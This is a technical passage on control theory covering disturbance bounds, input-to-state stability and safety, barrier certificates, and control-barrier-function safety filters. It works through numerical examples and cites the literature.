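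The value 0.385 is also the threshold at which a constant push destroys the equilibrium. With d held at 0.2, the equation has a stable resting state at 0.209 and an unstable one at 0.879. Raising d moves them towards each other until they merge at 0.577, when d reaches 0.385, and then disappear. The two thresholds agree because, in one dimension, a constant push of D is the worst case among all pushes of at most D. If two states start at the same point, the one under a varying push can never overtake the one under the constant push, because it would be moving no faster whenever the two were level.

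A disturbance can briefly exceed the limit without driving the state out of the basin. Under a constant push of 0.4, the state eventually escapes to infinity, but it moves slowly past 0.577, where its net velocity is only about 0.015. Starting from 0, it takes about 17 units of time to reach 1. If the push stops before then, the state is still in the undisturbed basin and returns to equilibrium.

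### A spring under a varying force

In two dimensions a constant push is no longer the worst case, and the theorem loses much more. Khalil's Example 4.9 is the weakening spring from the previous section with an outside force u added:

dx1/dt = x2, dx2/dt = -x1 + x1^3/3 - x2 + u(t), |u| ≤ d.

The spring pulls back with force x1 - x1^3/3, which peaks at 2/3 when x1 = 1. A constant force above 2/3 therefore leaves no resting state near 0. For smaller constant forces, a stable resting state remains.

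The Sambuz slides certify the system in the strip |x1| ≤ 1 with

V = 0.3x1^2 + 0.6x1x2 + 0.5x2^2 + x1^2/2 - x1^4/12.

In the strip, V lies between 0.2894|x|^2 and 0.9854|x|^2. Its derivative satisfies

dV/dt ≤ -0.4|x|^2 + 1.166|x|d.

With θ = 0.9, V falls wherever |x| ≥ 3.24d. The largest sublevel set that fits in the strip is V ≤ 0.5367, and the argument works if the ball of radius 3.24d fits strictly inside it, which requires d < 0.2278. The ultimate bound is then 5.98d. The general formula with r = 1 would give the stricter limit d < 0.167, because it uses the smaller starting set V ≤ 0.2894.

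These estimates are conservative. For d = 0.1 the ultimate bound is about 0.6, while a constant force of 0.1 moves the resting state by only 0.1. Part of the gap comes from the choice of θ, since a value close to 1 raises the disturbance limit to 0.253. Part comes from fitting round balls between elongated level curves. The estimates also assume the force always acts in the direction that raises V fastest.

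A varying force can push the mass out of the basin even if it never exceeds the constant-force limit of 2/3, because it can add energy on each swing. Suppose a force of size 0.65 pushes left until the mass settles at about -0.87. If the force then reverses, the mass swings right and stops at about 1.10. In a numerical integration, if the force reverses again at that moment, the mass passes -1.13, where the spring can no longer hold it against the force, and never comes back. The limit for varying forces therefore lies between 0.228 and 0.65.

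Schuster gives a more extreme example of why testing a system under frozen conditions doesn't show how it behaves when conditions vary. In the two-dimensional linear system dx/dt = A(t)x, the matrix A(t) rotates with time. Its eigenvalues are always -0.25 ± 0.66i, so the state would converge to 0 if the matrix stopped changing at any moment. With the matrix rotating, however, some trajectories grow like e^(0.5t), a factor of about 150 in ten units of time.

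### Input-to-state stability

The ultimate bound theorem is tied to one V with quadratic bounds. Eduardo Sontag introduced a more general description in 1989, called input-to-state stability (ISS). The system is now dx/dt = f(x, u), where the input u is the disturbance. It is ISS if, for every starting state and every bounded input, the solution exists for all time and satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup|u|).

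Here γ is a class-K function, and β is a class-K function of its first argument that falls to zero as t grows. The first term describes how the system forgets its starting state, and the second how far a disturbance of a given size can hold it from equilibrium. (Input-to-state safety adapts the idea to safe sets.)

The functions may be nonlinear because Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* starts from the principle that a notion of stability should not depend on the choice of coordinates. A nonlinear change of coordinates turns the usual linear estimate into the formula above.

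The matching certificate is an ISS-Lyapunov function. This is a smooth V, positive definite and growing without limit, such that

dV/dt ≤ -α(|x|) + σ(|u|)

for all x and u, where α and σ are unbounded class-K functions. Sontag and Yuan Wang proved in 1995 that a system is ISS if and only if it has such a function. One direction repeats the argument for the ultimate bound, because V falls whenever α(|x|) exceeds σ(|u|). For the other direction, they showed that an ISS system remains stable under disturbances that are suitably small compared with the state. They then applied a converse Lyapunov theorem to the system with all those disturbances included.

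For an example, take dx/dt = -x^3 + u and V = x^2/2. Then dV/dt = -x^4 + xu, and since xu is at most x^4/4 + (3/4)|u|^(4/3),

dV/dt ≤ -(3/4)x^4 + (3/4)|u|^(4/3).

So the system is ISS, and the state ends up within about |u|^(1/3) of 0. An input of 0.001 can hold the state at 0.1, which is 100 times the size of the input. ISS guarantees that small disturbances have small effects in the limit, but the effect can still be much larger than the disturbance.

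ISS also helps with building large systems from small ones, because when one ISS system drives another, the combination is ISS. Sontag obtains an ISS-Lyapunov function for the combination by adding suitably matched functions for the two parts.

### Stable without input, unstable with it

A linear system that is asymptotically stable without input is also ISS. *Introduction to input-to-state stability* (Dashkovskiy, 2025) lists what can go wrong in nonlinear systems: solutions may stop existing, bounded inputs may give unbounded states, and an input that fades to zero may leave the state far from equilibrium.

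The simplest counterexample is

dx/dt = -x + xu.

Without input, every state of dx/dt = -x + xu converges to 0 exponentially. With u held at 2, the equation becomes dx/dt = x, and every state except 0 diverges. No function γ of the input's size can bound the state, so the system is not ISS. If |u| always stays below some fixed number less than 1, every state still converges to 0, because xu is then a vanishing disturbance of the kind treated at the start of this section. In Schuster's example, dx/dt = -3x + (1 + 2x^2)u, the state can reach infinity in finite time. From x = 2 with u = 1, this takes about 0.4 units of time, so it makes no difference if the input fades to zero later.

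A weaper property, integral ISS, bounds the state using the total input over time instead of the input's peak. It still holds for dx/dt = -x + xu, whose solution is x(0) multiplied by e^(-t + ∫u). If the integral of |u| over all time is finite, the state converges to 0 even if the input briefly spikes. Sontag also gives dx/dt = -arctan(x) + u, where the restoring term never exceeds π/2 in size, so a constant input of 2 drives the state to infinity, although an input with a finite total does not.

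The worked example cannot be ISS in the full sense, since it escapes from 1.1 with no input. A bounded basin needs a local version of ISS that restricts both the starting states and the size of the disturbance. Sontag mentions in lecture slides (IEEE Control Systems Society, 2021) that many of the concepts extend to local stability. Grüne cites a theorem for disturbances added to the velocity. If the starting region lies in the basin of an asymptotically stable set, the ISS estimate holds there for some range of disturbances, but the theorem does not give the width of that range. The table above gives the numbers for the worked example. Its last column is γ(D), which has no value beyond D = 0.385. A system that starts closer to the edge of its basin can withstand less disturbance.

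### Smooth Lyapunov functions and robustness

All of these results assume that V has a gradient, which is closely connected with robustness. Teel and Praly (2000) prove in *A Smooth Lyapunov Function from a Class-KL Estimate* that a smooth Lyapunov function exists if and only if the stability is robust. Their result builds on work by Kurzweil and by Clarke, Ledyaev and Stern.

Robustness is defined using a tolerance δ(x) for each state x, positive everywhere except at the equilibrium. In a looser version of the system, the velocity at x can be any velocity the original system could have at a state within δ(x) of x, plus an error of up to δ(x), or any average of such velocities. The stability is robust if, for some choice of tolerance, all trajectories of this looser system stay in the basin and converge.

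A smooth V that falls at a definite rate implies robustness, because slightly changing the state or the velocity changes ∇V · f only slightly, so V keeps falling. To prove the converse, Teel and Praly use the looser system to find a larger one that is locally Lipschitz away from the equilibrium and still stable. They define a first V from the largest future distance over all its trajectories, with a weight that grows over time, and then smooth it. The margin of robustness makes this smoothing possible. Converse theorems for invariance and safety also depend on robustness.

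If f is continuous, as in all the differential equations so far, the condition holds automatically. Every asymptotically stable equilibrium then has some robustness throughout its basin, but the tolerance may be tiny and must shrink in places. In the worked example, the system still converges under any error that stays below, for example, 90% of |x| - |x|^3. This tolerance peaks at 0.346 and falls to zero at the equilibrium and at the edge of the basin.

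Clarke, Ledyaev and Stern also covered many discontinuous systems, provided that the velocities allowed at each jump include those on both sides and all those between them. If the equilibrium is stable and all the resulting trajectories converge to it, a smooth V exists. The condition can fail when a model specifies only one of the possible motions at a jump.

Discrete time makes such a failure easy to see. For states x ≥ 0, let

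x_next = x/2 if x ≤ 1, and x_next = 1 if x > 1.

From 3, the state goes to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and continues toward 0. No state moves outward, so 0 is asymptotically stable from every start. With an error of one billionth added at each step, the state goes from 3 to 1.000000001 instead. That is above 1, so the next state is also 1.000000001, and the system stays there forever. Any positive error, however small, has the same effect, so the system is stable but has no robustness.

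This system even has a Lyapunov function. If V = x up to 1 and V = x + 1 beyond it, V falls by at least half at every step. This V jumps at 1, and no continuous function could fall by half at every step, because states just above 1 move to 1, where a continuous V would have nearly the same value. The function V = x is continuous and falls at every step, but just above 1 it falls by arbitrarily little, so an arbitrarily small error can cancel the decrease. A decrease at every state therefore does not guarantee robustness for discontinuous systems in discrete time. V must also be continuous, and the amount it falls must not approach zero except near the equilibrium. In *Converse Lyapunov theorems and robust asymptotic stability for hybrid systems*, Cai, Teel and Goebel prove that the existence of a smooth Lyapunov function is equivalent to robustness for systems that combine continuous motion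 with jumps.

Discontinuities of this kind arise in practice when a controller must choose between two directions. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* describes a state on a circle with the target at the bottom. The controller moves the state clockwise if it is to the right of the top and anticlockwise if it is to the left. With perfect measurements, every state reaches the target. But near the top, a small measurement error can make the state appear to be on the other side, and the controller then drives it back towards the top. If the errors keep having this effect, the state hovers near the top indefinitely.

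Sontag reports a theorem that a feedback law that tolerates small measurement errors, however fast the controller samples, exists if and only if the system has a continuously differentiable control Lyapunov function, meaning a V that some available input can always make fall. Some systems have no such function, including a simple model of a shopping cart, whose wheels cannot slip sideways. For these systems, the controller can instead sample less often. If it keeps to its chosen direction long enough, the state moves farther from the top than the measurement error, and the next reading puts it on the correct side. Sontag proves that this works for any system that suitable inputs can steer to the equilibrium from every state, provided that the errors are small compared with the shortest interval between samples, although the state only reaches a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

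## How does a barrier certificate prove that an unsafe region is never reached?

A Lyapunov function proves that the state settles at an equilibrium or ends up near one. Often an engineer only needs to know that a system never enters an unsafe region. A barrier certificate proves this with a function B that is positive at every unsafe state and cannot become positive along any trajectory from the starting set. The states with B ≤ 0 then form a forward invariant set that contains all the starting states and none of the unsafe ones.

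### The conditions and a gap in the proof

Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, consider dynamics dx/dt = f(x, d), where the disturbance d may vary arbitrarily fast within a given set. They ask for a differentiable function B with

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state,
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state,
- dB/dt = ∇B · f(x, d) ≤ 0 for every allowed d, wherever B(x) = 0.

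The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a trajectory from the starting set reaches an unsafe state. B is at most zero at the start and positive at the end, and it changes continuously, so there is a last moment at which B = 0. After that moment B is positive, so it must have risen from zero, which the third condition seems to rule out.

Requiring dB/dt ≤ 0 wherever B = 0 doesn't quite prevent B from rising through zero, because B can still do so where its gradient vanishes, as with Nagumo's condition. If the undisturbed worked example starts between 1.1 and 1.5 and x ≥ 2 is unsafe, every trajectory enters the unsafe region, yet B = (x - 1.8)^3 meets all three conditions. Liu (2020), in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions*, notes that the original condition is unsound and that a strict inequality repairs it. If dB/dt < 0 wherever B = 0, then B is negative just after any moment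 at which it is zero, and the proof by contradiction is valid.

### Other versions of the third condition

Another fix is to require dB/dt ≤ 0 at every state in the region under study. B then never rises, so it cannot become positive. Prajna and Jadbabaie also give this version because it makes the set of certificates convex, so if two functions satisfy the conditions, their average does too. Convex optimisation can then search for a certificate efficiently.

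If the conditions on a certificate's rate of change apply only where B = 0, the average of two certificates may not be a certificate. Suppose the worked example starts between -0.5 and 0.5, x ≥ 2 is unsafe, and one certificate is zero at 0.6 and another at 0.9. Between these points the first is positive and the second is negative, and the conditions don't restrict how either one varies. Their average can therefore change from positive to negative as x increases, for example at 0.75. The state moves left there, so the average rises through zero along the trajectory and is not a certificate.

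However, requiring dB/dt ≤ 0 everywhere can rule out every polynomial B. Suppose that in the worked example the disturbance satisfies |d| ≤ 0.2, the system starts with |x| ≤ 0.5, and states with |x| ≥ 0.8 are unsafe. The previous section showed that the interval |x| ≤ c is robustly invariant for any c from about 0.209 to 0.879. With c = 0.5, B = x^2 - c^2 decreases at both boundary points whatever the disturbance, so checking the boundary is enough to prove safety. But at x = 0.1, a disturbance of 0.2 makes B increase. Every other polynomial fails too. Between -0.209 and 0.209 the disturbance can move the state in either direction, so a B that never increases must be constant on that interval. A polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere, so it can't separate the starting states from the unsafe ones.

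A bound proportional to B avoids this problem and keeps the search convex. It requires

dB/dt ≤ λB

throughout the region, for a fixed number λ. The quantity e^(-λt)B then never rises, so B(t) ≤ e^(λt)B(0), which is at most zero. *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013) finds that this condition becomes less conservative as λ falls from positive to negative values. A negative λ lets B rise while it is below zero, but in return B must fall wherever it is positive. With B = x^2 - 0.25, the bound holds for |x| ≤ 0.8 if λ = -0.1. At λ = -1 it fails near 0.8, where B would have to fall too fast. (Control barrier functions use a bound of the same kind.)

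| Condition | Convex search? | Extra requirements |
|---|---|---|
| dB/dt ≤ 0 at every state | Yes | None |
| dB/dt ≤ λB at every state, λ fixed | Yes | None |
| dB/dt ≤ 0 just outside the set B ≤ 0 | No | None |
| dB/dt < 0 where B = 0 | No | None |
| dB/dt ≤ 0 where B = 0 | No | Nonzero gradient there, f locally Lipschitz |

The third and fifth rows are among the versions that Maghenem and Sanfelice (2022), in *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions*, review.

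Dai, Gan and colleagues (2013), in *Barrier Certificates Revisited*, replace λB with any function ψ(B) for which solutions of dθ/dt = ψ(θ) that start at or below zero stay there. Their example is

dx1/dt = x1^2 - 2x1 + x2, dx2/dt = x1 + x2^2 - 2x2,

which starts within 0.1 of the origin and must stay closer than 0.5. No quadratic B meets the proportional bound over the whole plane, because far from the origin the cubic terms in dB/dt dominate. But B = x1^2 + x2^2 - 0.04 satisfies dB/dt ≤ -B + 2B^2 everywhere. Dai and colleagues aim to keep the search convex, but with a positive squared term, as here, the average of two valid functions can fail. In this case one can also restrict the region: up to distance 0.5 from the origin, the same B satisfies dB/dt ≤ -B.

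Two functions can also prove together that the unsafe region is never reached, even when neither is a certificate by itself. The first shows that trajectories stay in a set, so the second needs to satisfy its condition only on that set.

### Safety without convergence

Under the disturbance |d| ≤ 0.2, V = x^2/2 is no longer a Lyapunov function, since it can rise near 0. B = x^2 - 0.25 has the same shape but still works as a barrier certificate, because B may rise deep inside the certified set, B ≤ 0. A barrier certificate also does not require an equilibrium. The certified set can be unbounded or consist of several pieces, and trajectories inside it may circle forever or diverge.

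Prajna and Jadbabaie's first example is the weakening spring from the earlier sections, with an uncertain coefficient:

dx1/dt = x2, dx2/dt = -x1 + (p/3)x1^3 - x2,

where p is an unknown constant between 0.9 and 1.1. The spring starts within 0.5 of the state (1.5, 0), and the unsafe states are those within 0.4 of (-1, -1). For p = 1 the starting set contains the unstable equilibrium at (√3, 0), so some trajectories return to rest while others stretch to infinity. No Lyapunov function for the rest position can cover all these starts. A polynomial B of degree four proves that none of them reaches the unsafe set. Since p is constant, B may depend on it as well as on the state, which makes the test less conservative. Computing the reachable states over a finite time would not settle the question exactly, because trajectories that start near the unstable equilibrium can linger there for as long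 as one likes.

### Systems that also jump

A hybrid system mixes continuous motion with jumps, as when a thermostat switches a heater on. It has several modes, each with its own dynamics, and rules for when it may jump and where it lands. Prajna and Jadbabaie give each mode its own function B. Within a mode, the conditions are as before. For jumps they add that if B ≤ 0 before a jump, the new mode's B must be at most zero afterwards. The convex version requires

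B after the jump ≤ σ × (B before the jump)

for a fixed number σ ≥ 0.

The drifting state from the first section can be certified by hand. It falls at speed 1, a jump triples it once per unit of time, and negative values are unsafe. Let τ be the time since the last jump, and take

B = 1.5 - τ - x.

Between jumps, τ rises as fast as x falls, so B stays constant. Just before a jump, τ = 1 and B = 0.5 - x. Just after it, B = 1.5 - 3x, which is three times its previous value, so the jump condition holds with σ = 3. Where x is negative, B is above 0.5. The system therefore stays safe forever if it starts just after a jump with x ≥ 1.5, which agrees with the threshold found earlier.

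In Prajna and Jadbabaie's larger example, a controller has to stop a three-dimensional system from drifting too far. The system starts within 0.1 of the origin with the controller off. The controller switches on when |x1| reaches about 1 and off again when the state is back within roughly 0.2 of the origin. The task is to prove that |x1| never exceeds 5 if |d| ≤ 1. For this they searched for two polynomials of degree four, one per mode, in three steps:

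1. Requiring dB/dt ≤ 0 throughout each mode's region, they found functions that prove safety for |d| ≤ 0.005.
2. They kept these functions but allowed dB/dt ≤ λB, where λ is a polynomial in x and d. The same functions then worked for |d| ≤ 0.625.
3. They kept λ and searched for new functions, which reached |d| ≤ 1.

The unsound condition does not affect this result, because a bound of the form λB is sound even when λ varies.

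Chai and Sanfelice (2020), in *Forward Invariance of Sets for Hybrid Dynamical Systems (Part II)*, state the same two conditions for general sets. Under every disturbance, continuous motion must point into the set or along its edge, and jumps must land in the set. One of their applications keeps a ball bouncing within a range of heights even when its bounciness is uncertain.

### When does a safe system have a certificate?

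If a search finds no certificate, the system may still be safe. This raises the question of whether every safe system has a certificate. *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Rantzer, 2005) introduces its answer with a system of four states and the transitions 1→2, 2→3 and 2→4, where state 1 is the start and state 4 is unsafe. A certificate consists of four numbers, with B4 greater than B1, such that no transition leads to a larger number. Maximising B4 - B1 is a linear program. Its dual is to find a flow that enters at state 1, leaves at state 4, and is conserved in between. By linear programming duality, either a certificate or such a flow exists, but not both. Here the flow 1→2→4 exists, so the system is unsafe and has no certificate. If the transition between states 2 and 4 went from 4 to 2 instead, no flow could reach state 4, and B4 could be arbitrarily large.

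For dx/dt = f(x), the flow becomes a density that moves with the dynamics, appears in the starting set and disappears in the unsafe set. If no certificate exists, the Hahn–Banach theorem, which separates convex sets, yields such a density. The density can only move along trajectories, so some trajectory must go from the starting set to the unsafe set. This result assumes that f is continuously differentiable, that the starting set, the unsafe set and the whole region are compact, and that some function strictly decreases along trajectories everywhere in the region.

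The last assumption excludes densities that never enter or leave the region, such as one concentrated at an equilibrium. It therefore fails whenever the region contains an equilibrium or, as Maghenem and Sanfelice point out, a closed orbit. Prajna and Rantzer suggest cutting out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. If a Lyapunov function V proves convergence from every state, and the equilibrium is neither a starting state nor an unsafe one, then B only has to satisfy dB/dt ≤ 0 on the shell around the equilibrium where V lies between its smallest and largest values on the starting and unsafe sets. V strictly decreases along trajectories in this shell.

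This does not help if the equilibrium itself is unsafe. Suppose the worked example starts at 0.5 with no disturbance, and only the state 0 is unsafe. The state approaches 0 but never reaches it, so the system is safe, but none of the versions in the table can prove this. Any certificate B(x) would have to be at most zero at every state between 0 and 0.5. By continuity, B(0) ≤ 0 too, which contradicts the second condition.

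A certificate that depends on time can. For x ≥ 0, take

B(t, x) = 0.4 - x e^t.

The barrier function B(t, x) = 0.4 - x e^t proves that the system x' = -x + x^3 never reaches x = 0 when it starts at x = 0.5. For t ≥ 0, B is at most -0.1 at x = 0.5 and equals 0.4 at x = 0, so B would have to rise for the system to reach 0. It never rises while x ≥ 0, because x e^t changes at the rate x^3 e^t. Maghenem and Sanfelice prove that, under mild assumptions on the dynamics, a system is safe if and only if it has a time-varying barrier function. They construct the function from the states reachable within a finite time. If the function f that defines the dynamics is continuously differentiable, the barrier function can be too.

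### Robust safety yields a certificate

In the example above, any constant push to the left, however small, would drive the state into 0. Liu shows that a system that stays safe under small disturbances does have a certificate that depends on x alone. Suppose the system is safe for all disturbances d with |d| ≤ δ, and let Ω be the set of all states reachable under them, together with its boundary. Suppose also that Ω does not touch the unsafe set or its boundary, and that either Ω is bounded or f is Lipschitz with one constant everywhere. Then for every δ' smaller than δ, there is a B that satisfies the strict condition for all |d| ≤ δ'.

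The proof shows that Ω attracts nearby states when |d| ≤ δ'. Imagine a trajectory that starts just outside Ω and is still outside one unit of time later. The unused part of the disturbance, δ - δ', would be enough to steer another trajectory to the same place from a neighbouring point that is reachable from the starting set. But then that place would itself be reachable and so belong to Ω. Nearby states must therefore enter Ω within one unit of time, and a converse Lyapunov theorem provides a function V that is zero on Ω and falls around it. For a small enough c, V - c is the certificate. (For random noise, *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) uses related conditions to bound the probability of leaving a set within a fixed time.)

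Goebel, Sanfelice and Teel extend this result to non-Lipschitz dynamics in *Lyapunov-like Descriptions of Strong Forward Invariance for Differential Inclusions*. If a compact set K stays invariant under some disturbance whose allowed size is positive everywhere, there is a smooth V that is zero exactly on K and satisfies dV/dt ≤ -V nearby. For a set with a smooth enough boundary, this invariance is equivalent to the velocity pointing inward at some minimum speed all along the boundary. In the worked example, [-0.5, 0.5] is invariant in this sense but [-1, 1] is not.

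States just outside the interval from -1 to 1 move away, so any function that is zero on the interval and positive outside must rise at some point along their trajectories. Goebel and colleagues therefore allow V to grow, but at a rate at most proportional to V. When f is Lipschitz, they can build V from the distance to K. A trajectory that starts outside K and one that starts at the nearest point of K separate at most exponentially. The second trajectory stays in K, so the first trajectory's distance to K also grows at most exponentially. Within 0.1 of the interval from -1 to 1, for example, the squared distance V satisfies dV/dt ≤ 4.62V, so a state that starts at distance zero stays at distance zero.

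The margin is also necessary for some certificates. Goebel and colleagues note that dx/dt = 0 is safe for any two disjoint sets, since nothing moves, but no function can strictly decrease along its solutions.

### Reaching a target while avoiding danger

Many tasks combine safety with convergence. In a reach-avoid-stay task, every trajectory from the starting set must enter a target set within some fixed time and remain there, without ever entering the unsafe set. *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows that a single function V can certify both convergence and safety. V is defined on an open set D that contains the starting states and excludes the unsafe ones. It is zero on the set A to which the state should converge, goes to infinity at the edge of D, and satisfies dV/dt ≤ -V for every allowed disturbance.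 V therefore decays toward zero, so the state converges to A. The state also cannot leave D and become unsafe, because V would have to grow without bound.

For the worked example without disturbance, let x ≥ 0.8 be unsafe and A be the equilibrium at 0. Then

V = x^2 / ((0.8 - x)(1 + x))

has all these properties on the interval from -1 to 0.8. This is the whole set of states that converge safely. The basin extends to 1, but the states from 0.8 upwards are unsafe. Meng and colleagues prove that such a V always exists when A is compact, the unsafe set is closed and disjoint from A, and every trajectory from the starting set converges safely to an asymptotically stable A. As with the classical converse theorems, the proof gives no practical way to compute V. Some earlier proposals for a combined function required it to exist on the whole space and grow without limit, which implicitly forced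 the unsafe set to be unbounded and so excluded ordinary obstacles.

For reach-avoid-stay tasks the result is slightly weaker. If a system completes the task under all disturbances up to δ, a suitable V exists for every smaller bound but perhaps not for δ itself. A counterexample is dx/dt = -x + x^2 + d with |d| ≤ 0.25, where the state starts between -1 and -0.9, the target runs from -0.25 to 0.5, and x ≥ 0.6 is unsafe. With d held at 0.25 the velocity is (x - 0.5)^2, so the state rises towards 0.5 but never passes it, and the task succeeds. However, a state just above 0.5 would grow to infinity. The set in which the state ends up therefore does not attract nearby states on that side, so no V can decrease there. The same problem occurs in the disturbed worked example at its limit of D = 0.385, where the interval |x| ≤ 0.577 is still invariant but a constant disturbance carries away any state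 just outside it.

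## How can a controller be made to keep the state in a safe set?

The previous sections took the dynamics as given and asked what one can prove about them. A controller can also change the dynamics. Write the system as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where the input u is a force, a steering angle or some other quantity that the controller sets at each moment. The rate at which V or h changes now depends on u as well as on the state, so a certificate only has to show that some available input gives the right rate.

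The control Lyapunov function (CLF) mentioned earlier certifies convergence. It is a function V that some available input can always decrease, here at a rate satisfying dV/dt ≤ -γ(V) for some class-K function γ. Any Lipschitz controller that always picks such an input makes the equilibrium asymptotically stable. The control barrier function is the counterpart for safety.

### Control barrier functions

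As in Nagumo's test, let h be nonnegative on the safe set and negative outside it. Then h is a control barrier function (CBF) if there is an extended class-K function α such that, at every state in a region around the safe set, some available input gives

dh/dt = ∇h · f(x) + ∇h · g(x)u ≥ -α(h).

On the boundary, h = 0, so the condition reduces to Nagumo's condition. Inside the set, h may decrease, but the maximum rate of decrease shrinks to zero as h approaches zero. With α(h) = h, the condition is the bound dB/dt ≤ λB from the previous section, with B = -h and λ = -1, and a state that starts with h > 0 never reaches h = 0 in finite time. Outside the set, h is negative and must increase.

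An earlier definition required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, which, as Ames and colleagues explain, makes every level set of h invariant. Under this rule, a car could never get closer to the car ahead, however large the gap was.

This version of the main theorem assumes that h is a continuously differentiable CBF whose gradient is nonzero everywhere on the boundary. Any Lipschitz controller that always satisfies the inequality then makes the safe set forward invariant. The gradient and Lipschitz conditions serve the same purpose as in Nagumo's theorem. Conversely, if the safe set is compact, the gradient condition holds, and some controller keeps the set invariant, then h satisfies the CBF condition on the set for some α, though not necessarily the one a designer chooses.

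The safe set also attracts nearby states from outside, so if a small error pushes the state out of the set, the state moves back toward it. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) proves this with a Lyapunov function that is zero on the safe set and equal to -h outside it, assuming that the set is compact or that all solutions exist forever.

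### The safety filter

Often a designer already has a controller k(x) that does the job but takes no account of safety. A safety filter changes its command as little as possible. At each moment it solves

minimise |u - k(x)|^2 subject to ∇h · f(x) + ∇h · g(x)u ≥ -α(h).

The constraint is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. With one constraint and no limits on the input, the solution has a formula. If the command satisfies the inequality, the controller leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the controller adds the smallest correction that turns the inequality into an equality. Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting controller is locally Lipschitz, as the theorem requires, if ∇h · g is never zero.

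Take the worked example with an input and a disturbance,

dx/dt = -x + x^3 + u + d,

and suppose the state must stay within |x| ≤ 0.9. Let h = 0.81 - x^2 and α(h) = h, and leave out d for the moment. For positive x, the inequality becomes

u ≤ (0.81 + x^2 - 2x^4) / (2x).

At x = 0.8 the right side is about 0.394, so the filter reduces a command of 1 to 0.394 and leaves any command below 0.394 unchanged.

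Now suppose an operator holds the command at 1, starting from x = 0. Without the filter the state would run off to infinity, because 1 is above the limit of 0.385 found earlier. With the filter, the command passes unchanged until x is about 0.47. From there the filter reduces it steadily, towards 0.171 at x = 0.9, which is just enough to cancel the natural pull back to 0. The state approaches 0.9 and never crosses it. (At x = 0, ∇h · g = -2x is zero, so the condition of Xu and colleagues fails there. This does no harm, since the filter is inactive near 0 unless the command is enormous.)

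### Input-to-state safety

Next, let d take any values with |d| ≤ 0.2, while the filter still calculates as if d were zero. The disturbance can lower dh/dt by up to 2|x| × 0.2, so the filter guarantees only

dh/dt ≥ -h - 0.4|x|.

On the old boundary this allows h to fall, so the state can leave. Outside the boundary, however, -h is positive and grows with x^2, and it exceeds 0.4|x| once |x| passes about 1.12. The interval |x| ≤ 1.12 is therefore robustly invariant. This bound is tight, because the state does approach 1.12 if the operator keeps pushing outwards and d stays at 0.2. The uncontrolled system would diverge beyond 1, so only the filter's correction holds the state there.

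Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, turn this into a definition. A safe set is input-to-state safe (ISSf) if, for some class-K function γ and all disturbances up to some size, the larger set

h(x) ≥ -γ(sup|d|)

is forward invariant. They show that for α(h) = λh the amount by which h can go below zero shrinks in proportion to 1/λ. In the worked example, α(h) = 10h reduces the guaranteed interval from 1.12 to about 0.92. The price is later and sharper braking. At x = 0.8 the filter with α(h) = h lets the undisturbed state move outwards at a speed of 0.11, while with α(h) = 10h it allows 1.06. A computer that samples slowly, or a sensor with a delay, then has much less time to react.

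A controller that is safe without disturbances may fail completely with them. Kolathaya and Ames give the example

dx/dt = -x + x^2(u + d),

where x ≤ 2 is safe. With u = 0 and no disturbance, positive states simply fall towards zero. With d held at 1, a state that starts at 2 goes to infinity in about 0.69 units of time. Xu and colleagues prove that sufficiently small disturbances can only enlarge the set, and here anything up to 0.5 does no harm at all, but their theorem gives no figure for how small is small enough. Adding the input u = -x^2 repairs the example. The state then stays below 2 + d^2/4, or 2.25 for d = 1.

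### How much margin to add

The filter can also allow for disturbances by requiring dh/dt ≥ -α(h) plus some margin, where dh/dt is still calculated without d. The table compares several margins on the worked example, all with α(h) = h. "Reach" is the point the state approaches from 0 if the operator pushes outwards as hard as the filter allows.

| Margin | Largest command allowed at x = 0.8 | Reach with d = 0 | Reach with \|d\| ≤ 0.2 |
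|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| Worst case, 0.4\|x\| | 0.194 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| ISSf term, 4x^2/10 | 0.234 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Tunable ISSf term, 4x^2/(10e^(5h)) | 0.326 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Reciprocal term, 0.01/h | 0.357 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The worst-case margin subtracts the most harm that any allowed disturbance could do at the current state. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra, 2026) states the theorem for disturbances from a known compact, convex set. If some available input satisfies the inequality against all of them, the original safe set is robustly invariant, with no enlargement. However, the filter is just as cautious when there is no disturbance, so the operator in the example can't use anything beyond 0.72 even then.

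The ISSf term, from Kolathaya and Ames, is |∇h · g|^2/ε for some constant ε > 0. If the disturbance enters the system in the same way as the input, it can lower dh/dt by at most |∇h · g||d|. Completing the square shows that

|∇h · g|^2/ε - |∇h · g||d| ≥ -ε|d|^2/4,

so h never falls below -ε|d|^2/4 when α(h) = h. The filter can therefore work without knowing how large d may be, although one still needs a bound on d to calculate how far the set grows. With ε = 10 the formula guarantees |x| ≤ 0.954, somewhat looser than the 0.92 that a direct calculation gives.

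A constant ε requires a margin even far from the boundary, where none is needed. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) lets ε grow with h, so the margin shrinks with distance from the boundary. In the table, this gives the operator more room and keeps the disturbed state closer to the original limit.

Freire and colleagues object that ISSf allows small violations of the original set, which may be unacceptable in safety-critical uses. Engineers can address this by giving the filter a stricter limit than the real one. They already add such buffers by guesswork, and can use ISSf to calculate the size. To keep the disturbed state within |x| ≤ 0.9 with no other margin, the filter needs a limit of |x| ≤ 0.67 if α(h) = h, or |x| ≤ 0.88 if α(h) = 10h.

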